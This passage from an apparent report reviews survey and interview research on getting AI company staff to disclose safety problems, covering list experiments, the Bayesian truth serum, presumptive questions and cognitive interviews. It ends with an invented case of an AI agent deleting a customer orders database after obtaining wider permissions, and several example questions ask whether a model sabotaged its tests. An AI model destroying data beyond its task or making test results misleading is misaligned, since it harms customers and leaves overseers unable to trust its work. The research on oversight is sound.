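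Meisters and colleagues defend the crosswise model with a test that separates honesty from random answering. Both raise the estimate for rare bad behaviour, so a higher figure is weak evidence of honesty. For rare good behaviour, however, honesty should lower the estimate and random answering should raise it. They asked about 6,500 Germans about eight kinds of behaviour. When asked directly, 40% said they had stepped in to prevent violence against women or children, but the crosswise estimate was 30%. The figure for voluntary social work fell from 33% to 26%, and random answering can't explain either drop.

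The results for common bad behaviour were weaker. Under the crosswise model, a slightly smaller share admitted that they sometimes lie and a slightly larger share admitted that they had kept excess change, but neither difference was statistically significant. People in the crosswise groups were also more likely to abandon the survey (13% against 2%).

Meisters and colleagues object that questions about impossible or very rare events may seem pointless to people, and that cheaters in a laboratory game may have persuaded themselves that they played fairly. The second objection could explain why cheaters deny cheating, but not why honest players seem to admit it. Meisters and colleagues accept that their own study doesn't rule out a small share of random answers. That share hardly matters for common behaviour such as voting, but it matters a great deal for rare safety failures, which an investigator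 at an AI company would most often be asking about.

Detailed instructions and comprehension checks can reduce false admissions among well-educated respondents, as most AI engineers are. Sayed and colleagues add a control question whose answer they already know, use it to estimate the share of random answers, and then correct the result. The correction can still be wrong if respondents don't know the answer to the control question. Sayed and colleagues asked elite athletes whether they held a compulsory licence, and found that some didn't know they had one because their sports association had arranged it.

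Kuhn and Vivyan provide the most direct evidence on list experiments. They asked people in two countries whether they had voted and compared the answers with the respondents' actual turnout. Some people lied when asked directly, but the list experiments caused so many honest mistakes that the direct questions had fewer errors overall.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward truthful answers that nobody can check. Each evaluator says whether she has seen a test result left out, and also predicts what percentage of the others will say that they have. Her answer then earns an information score:

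information score = ln(share who gave that answer / average predicted share)

The natural logarithm, ln, is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted and negative when it is less common. The average is a geometric mean, which differs from the ordinary mean only when predictions differ. If 30% admit having seen an omission and everyone predicted 15%, each admission scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, and each denial scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19.

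In theory, this rewards honesty because people treat their own experience as evidence about others. Suppose the evaluators all start out believing that the share who have seen an omission is either 10% or 40%, with equal probability. An evaluator who has seen one should now consider 40% the more likely share and, weighing both possibilities, predict 34%. One who hasn't should predict 22%. The group's average prediction includes the lower predictions of people who have seen nothing, so the evaluator who has seen an omission expects "yes" to be more common than the group predicts. If everyone else is honest, she can expect to score about 0.17 by admitting it and −0.12 by denying it. The evaluator who has seen nothing can expect 0.02 for an honest denial and −0.33 for a false admission.

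Since the information score depends on the predictions, people need a reason to predict carefully too. They therefore also receive a prediction score. With q as the share who actually say yes and r as the evaluator's prediction, it is

prediction score = q × ln(r/q) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − q))

An exact prediction of the share scores zero, the best possible result. If 30% say yes, a prediction of 15% scores −0.07 and a prediction of 5% scores −0.32. The investigator multiplies this score by a positive weight and adds it to the information score.

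Prelec proved that telling the truth is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, but none gives people a higher expected information score. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is, and that people whose experiences differ draw different conclusions from them. It also assumes that respondents care only about their expected score and that the group is too large for one person to noticeably change the averages. A group of sixteen colleagues is too small to meet the last condition, and its members may well disagree from the start about how carefully their company reports its tests.

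The score can't identify liars. In the first example, an honest evaluator who has seen nothing gets −0.19, the same as a colleague who is hiding something.

The best-known application is to scientists' own misconduct. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices with Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012), Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked about 2,000 academic psychologists in the United States whether they had engaged in any of ten practices, from leaving out measurements to inventing data. They told a randomly chosen group that they would donate to a charity of each respondent's choice, and would give more for answers that were more truthful according to Prelec's scoring.

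Admissions rose most for some of the practices that are harder to defend. The share who admitted falsifying data was 0.6% without the incentive and 1.7% with it, and the share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%. The share who admitted failing to report all of a study's measures, the nearest equivalent to leaving a safety result out of a report, rose only from 63% to 67%. John and colleagues had no records to check the answers against, so they too had to assume that more admissions meant more truth. Few of the psychologists are likely to have worked through the formula, and simply being told that their honesty would be scored may have caused much of the effect.

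In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited* (2016), Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz made the main criticism. They argued that some items were worded ambiguously and covered harmless conduct, such as leaving out a measurement that has nothing to do with the paper. They also pointed out that the share of people who have ever done something is a poor measure of how often they do it. When they surveyed German psychologists with clearer questions and asked about frequency too, they got much lower figures.

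The statement about safety tests has the same faults. A result might be missing from a report because the test software crashed or because the report was a two-page summary. An investigator would learn more by asking whether the evaluator had in the past year seen someone leave out a valid result that made the model look more dangerous.

Payment also raises a problem specific to employees. Paying an evaluator according to her answer means linking the answer to her, which is what she fears. Donations to charity avoid this, since the investigator can add them up without knowing who earned what. But an evaluator who thinks she could lose her job over an admission is unlikely to make one for a slightly larger donation.

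### Uses in connection with AI

There seems to be no published case of an AI company or external assessor using any of these methods with staff. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to language models rather than people. The closest examples with people are surveys of those who use AI when they perhaps shouldn't.

Nguyen and Goto ran a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates, whose universities can expel them for repeated cheating. The experiment's estimate of the share who had cheated with ChatGPT was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly. Nguyen and Goto had no record of who had cheated, so false admissions may account for some of the difference.

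Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, came closer to checking people's answers against their behavior. They surveyed 2,500 people who do paid online research tasks, work similar to that of the contractors who supply AI companies with data. Asked directly, 11% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment put the figure at 14%, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also examined the chat histories of 408 other workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and found that 68% had used it on a study.

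About 63% of the surveyed workers were also weekly ChatGPT users. If they behaved like the 408, the list experiment should have found AI use in at least 43% of the whole sample, three times what it did find. The comparison is rough, because the 408 had completed an average of more than 1,700 studies each, so they had many chances to use AI at least once. But it suggests that the list experiment missed most of the people it was meant to find. Some of them may have distrusted the method, and many may have forgotten. Only 13.5% of the 408 had used ChatGPT in 2% or more of their studies, and someone who pasted in a single question two years ago may not remember it.

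## Experiments on how to ask: question wording, evidence and rapport

Randomised response and list experiments need hundreds of respondents, so they can't help an assessor who has an hour with one engineer. The assessor can still choose how to word the questions, when to show any evidence and how to treat the person answering. In the most useful experiments on these choices, the researchers knew what an honest answer would contain because they had given participants the secret.

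### Asking as if there is a problem

*Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of question. General questions don't mention a problem, the second kind assumes there isn't one, and presumptive questions assume there is one.

In one experiment, 219 people at a university laboratory each tried to sell a used iPod in an online chat, for a bonus of 5% of the selling price. They knew from their instructions that it had frozen twice and that restarting it had wiped all the music. The "buyer" was a script that asked each seller one of three questions.

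| Buyer's question | Sellers who mentioned the fault |
|---|---|
| "What can you tell me about it?" | 8% |
| "It doesn't have any problems, does it?" | 61% |
| "What problems does it have?" | 89% |

In another experiment, 101 people played a hiring manager at a consulting firm and expected an extra dollar if the candidate took the job. Their briefing said that staff had filed 162 complaints since the firm settled a lawsuit over how it treated them. The candidate, who was working for the researchers, mentioned the firm's past troubles and then asked about its culture in one of three ways. When the candidate asked what the manager could say about the culture, 12% admitted that there had been complaints. When the candidate suggested that there had been no major complaints since the lawsuit, 39% admitted them. All 35 managers who were asked how many complaints there had been admitted them.

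Managers who were asked the general question filled their answers with good news, such as free coffee and casual Fridays. They rated their own honesty about as highly as the other managers rated theirs. An engineer who answers "How did testing go?" with a list of successes may likewise feel that she has hidden nothing.

Minson and colleagues also ran online surveys about people's real conduct. They asked 900 people to imagine a job interview and answer a question about faking a sick day, gossiping about a coworker or using work time for personal email. Nobody admitted the behaviour in reply to a general question, 19% did when the question was worded as if they hadn't done it, and 28% did when it was worded as if they had. For gossip alone, the choice between the last two wordings made no difference. In a smaller survey, students admitted to an average of 5.9 out of 23 kinds of risky or unethical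 behaviour when asked how many times they had done each, and 4.0 when the questions were worded as if they hadn't. Because the researchers didn't know what people had really done, some of the extra admissions could be false.

### Why it might work

Minson and colleagues think that people use a question to judge the person asking it. From a general question, people infer that the asker knows little and won't push, while from a presumptive one they infer that the asker knows about such problems and will persist. VanEpps returned to the idea in a later review with Hart, *Questions and deception* (2022), which treats every question as a signal of what the asker knows and expects to hear.

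The iPod sellers rated the buyer who asked what problems the iPod had as more knowledgeable and more assertive, but those ratings statistically explain only part of the effect on honesty. Perceived knowledge accounted for about two-fifths of the effect of mentioning problems at all, and perceived assertiveness for about an eighth of the effect of presuming them. Sellers also gave the ratings after they had answered, so some may have judged the buyer knowledgeable because they had just admitted a problem. A voting survey by Hanmer, Banks and White, which Minson and colleagues cite, provides better support. In that survey, people who thought the researchers would check their answers admitted more often that they hadn't voted.

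Presumptive questions may also work because they make hiding a fault more uncomfortable. A seller who is asked "What can you tell me about it?" can avoid mentioning the fault by talking about the preloaded songs, without saying anything false. If the question is "What problems does it have?", the seller has to lie outright to keep the secret, and many people who are willing to leave something out are not willing to lie, though some are. In a negotiation experiment with 74 pairs of people, Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, found that direct questions were particularly good at reducing lies of omission but might increase outright lies.

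The need to lie may not be the whole explanation. If it were, any question that mentioned problems should work about equally well. In the iPod experiment, about two-thirds of the improvement came from mentioning problems at all, even in a sentence that invited the seller to deny them. In the hiring experiment, about two-thirds came from presuming that there had been complaints, but the presumptive question also asked for a number, which may have made it harder to avoid answering.

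Minson and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a specific question with no assumption either way, such as "Has it had any problems?" They also cite evidence that asking directly doesn't always help. In a study by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein, people admitted less unethical behaviour, and worried more about privacy, when asked about the behaviour outright than when asked indirectly.

### When a presumption plants a false report

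Everyone in the iPod and hiring experiments had a real problem to disclose, so those experiments can't show how often presumptive questions produce false reports. Research on eyewitnesses suggests that the wording of a question can produce them. In the car accident experiment by Loftus and Palmer, changing one verb in a question changed what people later said they had seen. In 1975 Loftus asked some viewers of another film how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn. The film showed no barn, but a week later these viewers were more likely to recall one than viewers whose question hadn't mentioned it.

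Survey questions can have a similar effect on beliefs. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs* (2023) reports that people who had answered a standard question about a conspiracy theory were significantly more likely to endorse it later.

Minson and colleagues suggest that people in the car experiment may have guessed from the word "smashed" that the experimenter, who had seen the film, thought the cars were going fast. If so, the question changed their answers without changing their memories. This distinction matters for theories of memory, but the assessor gets a wrong answer either way.

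The risk depends on what the question assumes. "What problems does the model have?" assumes only that it has some, which is true of every model, and leaves the engineer to name them. "How often did the model sabotage its tests?" assumes that a particular event happened. The barn question was probably worse, because it was about speed and mentioned the barn only in passing, so viewers had little reason to consider whether there was one.

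Whether a presumptive question works better than a neutral one also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose that 10 of 100 engineers saw a model sabotage a test, and that a neutral question gets six true reports and no false ones. A presumptive question might get nine true reports but also lead 5% of the other 90 engineers to describe some ambiguous transcript as sabotage. About a third of the reports would then be false. If 80 of the engineers had seen the problem, the same rates would give 72 true reports and one false one. These figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured the rate of false reports for such questions.

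Minson and colleagues also advise keeping presumptive questions for common problems, but for social reasons. In an online experiment with 500 people, admissions of using work time for personal email rose from 7% when the question assumed that people didn't do it to 30% when it assumed that they did. For playing online games at work, which is rarer, the figures were 1% and 2%, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought less of an interviewer who asked a presumptive question than of one who asked a general question, and liked the one who presumed gaming least. The hiring managers had shown no such resentment, perhaps because they knew that the complaints were real.

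### Holding evidence back

Sometimes an assessor already has evidence, such as a log showing that an engineer opened a transcript she hasn't mentioned. The engineer's manner is unlikely to reveal whether she is hiding it. A meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%.

Researchers at the University of Gothenburg developed an interviewing method called the strategic use of evidence. The interviewer first asks for an account in the person's own words, then asks specific questions that give the person a chance to mention or deny the facts, and only then reveals the evidence. Showing it at the start would let a liar build a story around it. If a witness saw a suspect's car near a burglary, for example, the interviewer asks the suspect whether he owns a car, what it looks like and where he drove it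 that day. Innocent people tend to mention such facts freely because they see no danger in them, while guilty people tend to leave them out or deny them.

Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested the method in 2006 with 82 police trainees, half of whom had taken a course of about three hours. Each trainee questioned a mock suspect who had either stolen money from a briefcase or handled the briefcase for an innocent reason, so fingerprints on it didn't prove guilt. The trained interviewers judged 85% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained ones. Trained interviewers disbelieved 15% of the innocent suspects, while untrained interviewers disbelieved 43%.

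Later results are less striking. Luke, Hartwig and Joseph (2016), in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence technique*, tried the course on American officers. Trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained officers 43%, according to *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025). Many of these officers were experienced, and novices may be easier to teach. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use*, had interviewers practise on suspects simulated by a language model, and found preliminary evidence that the skill carried over to interviews with mock suspects.

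*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often when interviewers revealed it late or bit by bit than when they revealed it early. It also found signs that small studies were inflating some effects, and it recommends considerable caution about the effect sizes.

The method suits an interview with someone the assessor has reason to suspect of hiding something. It needs independent evidence, which should point to a problem without proving it, because conclusive evidence makes the interview unnecessary. It is also better at exposing contradictions than at uncovering new facts. *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues, 2024) tested this in interviews with 101 people playing guilty suspects. Late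 disclosure produced more contradictions but didn't get people to reveal anything new. Lina Nyström at the University of Gothenburg is trying to fix this. According to the university's *Strategic presentation of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, she presents evidence so that holding back looks like a poor way to seem innocent, and suspects tend to become more forthcoming.

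This method is a poor fit for routine reviews of a model release. The mock suspects had just handled the briefcase, so any who contradicted the evidence probably hadn't forgotten. An engineer who contradicts a six-month-old log may well have forgotten, and withholding the log to catch a lie also withholds something that would jog her memory. She may also resent learning that the assessor had it all along. Polman and colleagues found that the timing of disclosure didn't affect rapport, but their participants were playing a role and wouldn't have to deal with the interviewer again, as an engineer might at the next release.

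The assessor may still do better not to open by reading out the log. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews* (2025), a briefing for police, warns that pressing people early with a lot of evidence often produces unreliable statements. In a routine review, the assessor could say at the start that there is a log, ask the engineer for a short account in her own words, and then go through the log with her. Nobody appears to have tested this compromise with employees.

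### Rapport and coercion

Presumptive questioning, taken far enough, becomes accusation. In the Reid technique, an influential American method of police interrogation, the interrogator says he is certain the suspect is guilty, makes denial seem hopeless and offers moral excuses for the crime. The main alternative is an information-gathering interview, in which the interviewer builds rapport, asks open questions and lets the suspect explain.

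Meissner (2014) pooled five field studies and twelve laboratory experiments on accusatory and information-gathering interrogation. In the field studies, both approaches got more confessions than direct questioning, but the researchers couldn't tell which confessions were true. In the experiments, where they could tell, accusatory methods increased both true and false confessions, while information gathering reduced false confessions without reducing true ones. Twelve experiments is a small sample, and the crimes in them were usually trivial.

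Studies of real investigations support the same conclusion, though less firmly. *Interviewing strategically to elicit admissions* cites several in which humane approaches, such as building rapport, got more confessions than dominant ones. Cause and effect may be hard to separate in these studies, since it is easier to be pleasant to someone who is already talking.

Britain's experience suggests that police can give up most of the pressure and lose few confessions. A 1984 law, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, tightened the rules for questioning suspects in England and Wales. Irving and McKenzie counted 165 persuasive tactics in 60 interrogations in 1979, and 42 in 68 interrogations in 1986. Many officers believed that confessions had dropped as a result. In two studies from before the change, 61% and 68% of suspects confessed or made admissions, compared with 59%, 55% and 46% in three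 later studies. The two lowest figures come from samples with more serious cases, in which suspects confess less often anyway. Any real fall was probably modest, and some of the lost confessions may have been false.

International standards have since incorporated this approach. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) are usually called the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN special rapporteur on torture. A committee of experts adopted them in May 2021 after about four years of work. They aim to replace coercive interrogation with interviews that build rapport, seek accurate information rather than a confession, and include legal safeguards. They draw on existing research and add no new experiments.

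This research provides little direct evidence about interviewing an engineer, whose position is very different from that of a suspect in custody. But an employer can also coerce her, because it can dismiss her. If the principles carry over, an interviewer should tell her why the interview is taking place, who will read the notes and whether she may bring someone with her. Assessors can build rapport and still ask presumptive questions, provided that the questions presume faults in the model and not guilt on her part.

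### Questions about a model release

The questions below are for an engineer who worked on a recent release. The last column gives the evidence for each change.

| Weak version | Stronger version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "How did testing go?" | "What problems did the model still have at release?" | iPod experiment |
| "Testers didn't make any serious complaints, did they?" | "How many serious complaints did testers make?" | Hiring experiment |
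| "How often did the model sabotage its tests?" | "Did you see any version of the model make a test result misleading?" | Experiments on leading questions; the neutral wording is an extrapolation |
| "Just answer as best you can." | "I'll be comparing what people tell me with the test logs." | Voting survey |
| "The log shows you opened the failed run. Why didn't you report it?" | "Take me through that day. Which runs did you look at?" (The log comes afterwards.) | Experiments with mock suspects |
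| "You must have known it wasn't ready." | "What would you have checked if you'd had another week?" | Research on police interviews, for the tone only; the wording is an extrapolation |

The first two changes have the best support, because they are worded almost the same as the questions Minson and colleagues tested. Applying them to engineers is still an extrapolation, because the participants in those experiments were strangers of roughly equal status who stood to lose a dollar or two by being honest. Minson and colleagues suspect that a manager might react badly to an assertive question from a subordinate, so a junior evaluator may find it harder than an outside assessor to ask a head of research what is wrong with the model. Interviewers and survey writers can easily ask the weak question about testers' complaints by accident.

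The question about misleading results applies less pressure but produces fewer false reports, which is sensible when the event is rare. If the engineer says yes, the assessor can ask which version it was and where the transcript is, and then check. If several colleagues have already described the same episode, the assessor can safely presume that it happened and ask the engineer what she saw. Preparing in this way is the first advice in Harvard Business Review's *How to Phrase Your Questions When You Need Honest Answers* (2025), which draws on the same research on question phrasing.

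The warning about the test logs must be true, and the assessor should give it to everyone so that nobody feels singled out. The assessor can still hold back a particular log, since the warning reveals that records exist but not what they contain. The questions about the failed run are for an engineer the assessor suspects of hiding it.

General questions did badly in every experiment by Minson and colleagues, but the researchers always knew what the problem was, and an assessor often doesn't. Minson and colleagues accept that a general question at least lets people raise something nobody thought to ask about. It probably belongs at the end of the interview, after the specific questions have shown that the assessor knows the subject. "What should I have asked you about?" may work better there than "Is there anything else?" because it presumes that the assessor has missed something, but that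 is a guess based on the iPod result.

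## Cognitive interviewing: helping witnesses remember and testing what questions mean

An engineer who is willing to answer may still have forgotten the event or misread the question. In the 1980s, psychologists developed the cognitive interview to help witnesses recall events, and survey researchers developed cognitive pretesting to check how people understand a survey question before anyone relies on the answers. Both groups called their method cognitive interviewing, but evidence that one method works does not show that the other does.

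### How the cognitive interview works

The American psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman designed the cognitive interview for police officers whose witnesses wanted to help but remembered little. They published an expanded version in 1992, and most later work builds on it.

The interviewer first chats with the witness to put her at ease, then explains that she should do most of the talking, because she knows what happened and the interviewer doesn't. In an ordinary police interview, by contrast, the officer asks a string of short questions, and the witness learns to give short answers and wait for the next question.

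Next the interviewer asks her to put herself back in the situation by picturing the place and recalling what she was thinking and feeling. Memories are easier to recall with cues that were present when they formed, and the witness can supply many of those cues herself. The interviewer then asks her to report everything, including fragments and details that seem trivial, because witnesses are poor judges of what will matter to an investigation and one small detail may bring back another. She should say when she doesn't know something rather than guess.

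She then tells the whole story in her own words. The interviewer doesn't interrupt, even when she pauses. The interviewer asks questions only after she finishes, following the order of her account instead of the order on a form. If she described a car and then its driver, the interviewer asks everything about the car while she is picturing it. Jumping between subjects would make her recall each scene several times.

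Two further steps are optional. The interviewer may ask the witness to recount the events in a different order, usually backwards. People who tell a story forwards tend to fill gaps with what normally happens, and telling it backwards makes this harder. The interviewer may also ask the witness to describe the scene from another person's position. Many interviewers leave out the second step because it seems to invite guesswork.

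### More details, and a few more errors

*The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) pooled 25 years of experiments. Cognitive interviews increased the number of correct details by about 1.2 standard deviations over ordinary interviews, which means the average witness in a cognitive interview reports more correct details than almost nine in ten witnesses in an ordinary one. Errors also increased slightly, and the share of details that were correct stayed about the same.

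Because the accounts are longer, they contain more errors in total even when the share of correct details stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Protecting Eyewitness Evidence*, Gabbert, Hope and Fisher showed 55 people a film, less than three minutes long, of an attempted car break-in. Some then had a cognitive interview without the two optional steps, some filled in a booklet based on it, and some wrote down all they could remember. The error counts below are estimates from the other two columns.

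| Method | Correct details | Share of details that were correct | Errors, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interview | 84.5 | 93% | 6 |
| Self-administered booklet | 70.7 | 89% | 9 |
| Free written account | 41.5 | 91% | 4 |

An investigator who can check details against logs should be glad to accept two extra errors to get 43 extra facts. An outside assessor without access to the logs has more reason to hesitate, because she can't tell which details are wrong. Even the best group reported only about an eighth of the 699 details the researchers had listed for the film.

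Most of these experiments used short films and calm volunteers with nothing at stake. In the best-known field test, Fisher, Geiselman and Michael Amador trained seven detectives in Miami in 1989. The detectives then got 47% more information from real victims and witnesses than they had before the training, and 63% more than untrained colleagues. Nobody could check most of that information against a recording of the crime, so the accuracy figures have to come from the laboratory.

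The main practical drawback is time. In surveys cited by Gabbert and colleagues, British police officers reported that they rarely had time for a full cognitive interview. The method also takes skill, and the interviewer in the film experiment had first completed six hours of lectures, six hours of exercises and ten practice interviews. A company could train two or three people to this standard, but probably not everyone who might have to talk to a colleague after an incident.

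### Writing it down the same day

Witnesses fill in the booklet, called the self-administered interview, without an interviewer. They are asked to think back to the scene, write down everything without guessing, describe the people involved and draw a sketch. The booklet ends with questions about things witnesses often forget to mention, such as the lighting and who else was there.

Accounts written in the booklet were less accurate than those from the cognitive interview, perhaps because the warnings against guessing were too easy to miss. Gabbert and colleagues moved those warnings onto separate lines for a second experiment, which tested whether an early account protects memory. They showed the same film to 42 office workers, and half of them filled in the booklet straight afterwards, which took about 30 minutes. A week later everyone wrote a free account. Those who had used the booklet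 reported an average of 62 correct details, compared with 46 for the others, and 93% of the details they reported were correct, compared with 88%.

This may be the most useful result for AI companies in the literature on witnesses. Outside assessors often arrive weeks or months after the event, when no interviewing technique can recover what witnesses have forgotten. Writing for half an hour on the day takes little effort. But the comparison was with people who had done nothing, so it doesn't show that the booklet preserves memory better than half an hour with a blank page.

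Similar forms have done fairly well in tests on workplace accidents. *Improving workplace incident investigations by enhancing memory recall* (MacLean, Stinson and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 196 people watched a filmed incident and then filled in either a standard investigation form or one based on memory research. People who used the second form gave a larger number of accurate details, but a smaller share of the details they gave were accurate.

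A later version avoided that drawback. MacLean, Gabbert and Hope (2019), in *The Self-Administered Witness Interview Tool (SAW-IT)*, showed students a film in which a forklift truck hits someone at a blind corner in a timber yard. Half the students used a one-page form modelled on a construction company's, which told them to be specific and descriptive. The rest used a longer form with the memory instructions, a sketch and a checklist of factors covering people, equipment, procedures and surroundings. The longer form produced more correct details and more precise ones ("white hard hat" instead of "hat"), and about 86% of the factual details were correct with either form.

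It also produced many more opinions, such as that the driver was going too fast. An investigator has to separate these from observations, but they have some value. People who used the longer form put less of the blame on the driver and the pedestrians and more on other things at the site. The checklist may simply have reminded them that equipment and layout can cause accidents. A similar list on an AI incident form could include the agent's permissions, the wording of its instructions, the alerts and the staffing at the time.

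In long incidents, witnesses also muddle the order of events and who did what. With the timeline technique, the witness sets out the events along a line and attaches people and actions to them. In *Who?*, Hope, Mullis and Gabbert (2013) compared it with free recall of an event involving several offenders. Witnesses who used the timeline reported more correct details both immediately and two weeks later, with fewer sequence errors and no loss of accuracy. CREST's *A timeline helps interviewees recall and report events*, a guide for interviewers, attributes the benefit to the limits of working memory, because a witness who can see the sequence doesn't have to hold it in her head while she searches for the next detail. The technique would suit an incident in which an agent ran for nine hours under three successive engineers.

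### Witnesses who have already talked

Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003), in *Memory conformity*, tested how discussing an event with another witness affects what people report. They showed the two members of each pair different films of the same event, so each saw some things the other didn't. Some pairs then discussed the event before each person took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail they had learned only from their partner.

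Two accounts can agree because one witness copied the other, which leads an investigator to count a single observation twice. But discussion doesn't always make accounts worse. In the workplace experiment from 2011, people who discussed the incident with other witnesses reported no better or worse than people who hadn't. *Recounting a Common Experience* describes studies in which pairs of witnesses gave more accurate testimony when they were interviewed together, because they removed each other's errors. The pairs in the 2003 experiment had unknowingly seen different films, which is about the worst case for discussing what they saw.

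It is sensible to take individual accounts before any group post-mortem meeting. The group can still correct mistakes, and the investigator keeps a record of what each person believed beforehand. Engineers who repair a system together have to talk as they work, so their accounts will never be fully independent, but the interviewer can ask each of them which parts they saw and which they learnt from the team chat. An early written account may also help. MacLean and colleagues report that people who had completed the police booklet were better at resisting misleading information they met later.

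Background gossip can distort witnesses' accounts as much as talk about the event itself. In the forklift experiment, students who read after the film that the driver had a record of accidents put 47% of the blame on him, compared with 27% among students who read that his record was clean. The paper's abstract reports that neither form prevented this bias, but the sample was too small to test whether the longer form reduced it, because a third of the original 153 participants had misjudged the driver's record and were excluded from the analysis. The finding about blame is fairly clear. An AI company whose staff already think of one model or team as reckless should expect their memories of an incident to be biased against it.

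### Knowing how it ended

By the time anyone investigates an incident, everybody knows the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on the effect of this knowledge. Students read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Before estimating, some also read an outcome presented as the true one, but for most of them it was false.

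Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that Britain won gave it 57%. The stated outcome looked more likely in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In the passage, British officers learnt caution only after sharp reverses, and students who believed Britain had won thought this much more relevant than the others did. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still overestimated how much they would have foreseen.

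Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one clear success with 890 people and two failures, which may share the same data. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and only a small effect when all the comparisons were pooled. Researchers have also found the bias in many experiments that don't use these passages about obscure wars, and in practical settings such as medical diagnosis and safety engineering. Its size in any particular interview is unknown.

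Hindsight makes an ignored alert look like an obvious warning. An engineer may then blame herself for missing it, or "remember" that she had been uneasy all along. Investigators are just as prone to hindsight bias. According to *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's retrospective, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. After an AI incident, an investigator can ask what else the alert could have meant and how many similar alerts had been false alarms. Chat messages from before the failure are even better, because their writers didn't know what was coming.

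### Asking experts how they decided

The cognitive interview recovers what a witness saw. An investigator often also wants to know why an experienced person thought something was safe, and that person may never have put the reasons into words. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes an interview designed to draw out such reasons. According to *Critical Decision Method*, a short account on Gary Klein's website, the method began as a project with fire commanders for a US Army research institute.

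The interviewer picks one real incident that wasn't routine and goes over it with the expert several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. They then build a timeline together and mark the points where a decision was made or could have gone differently. At each point the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what it reminded her of, whether the situation looked typical, what she expected next and which other options she considered. On the last pass the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as what a beginner would have missed. Asking about a particular event works better than asking for general rules, because experts often can't state the rules they follow.

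The method has spread to medicine and the armed forces. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development* describes its use with programmers who were expert at debugging complex systems, which is close to the work of an on-call engineer. The evidence for the method is of a weaker kind than the evidence for the cognitive interview. Researchers can test the cognitive interview by filming a car park and counting the details a witness gets right, but they have no recording of which cues a fire commander noticed. An expert who acted on habit may also sincerely give a good reason afterwards, so it is best to treat her explanation as a hypothesis and check it against what she did and what other experts notice in similar cases.

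### An interview after an AI agent causes damage

An invented case shows how the methods fit together. A company asks an AI agent to delete some unused test databases, and at 2:10 a.m. the agent deletes a database that holds customers' orders. The on-call engineer had approved its request for wider permissions shortly before. She restores the data from a backup by 5 a.m., spends half an hour writing down what she remembers, and goes home. An interviewer sees her the next afternoon.

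The interviewer tells her who will read the notes, and that there is a log of what the agent did and when, which they will go through together later. If she reads the log first, she may find it hard to separate what she knew that night from what she has just read. She should also know that nobody is holding the log back to catch her out, as police might with evidence.

"You were there and I wasn't," the interviewer says, "so I'll mostly listen. Go back to the start of your shift. Where were you sitting? What was on your screen, and what were you expecting from the night?" The interviewer asks the engineer to report everything she remembers, even fragments, and says that "I don't know" is a good answer. She then gives her free account, describing a quiet evening, a run of permission requests from the agent, an alert, and the moment she realised the orders were gone.

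The questions follow her story, so when she mentions the requests, the interviewer asks more about them: "You said they kept coming. Picture the last one. What can you see?" She remembers a grey box and the word "cleanup", but no database name, and the interviewer doesn't suggest one. They draw a timeline, and then she goes through the events backwards from the moment she cut off the agent's access. This reminds her of a second, smaller alert that she had taken for a monitoring fault. The interviewer leaves out the change of perspective, since asking how things looked to the agent would produce speculation.

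At the permission request, the interviewer switches to Klein's kind of question and asks the witness what made the request look normal, whether she had seen others like it, and what would have made her stop. She says she had approved eleven that evening, all harmless, and by the end was no longer reading them.

They open the log only after she has given her account. It shows that the last request named the orders database, that she approved it four seconds after it appeared, and that the smaller alert came after the deletion, not before it as she had remembered. The interviewer writes these corrections next to her original account without overwriting it, so that a later reader can see which parts came from memory. The company could have found the four seconds and the eleven earlier approvals in the log alone, but only she could explain that she had stopped reading and why the alert looked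 like a fault. The company needs to know both before it redesigns the approval step.

### When the witness doesn't want to help

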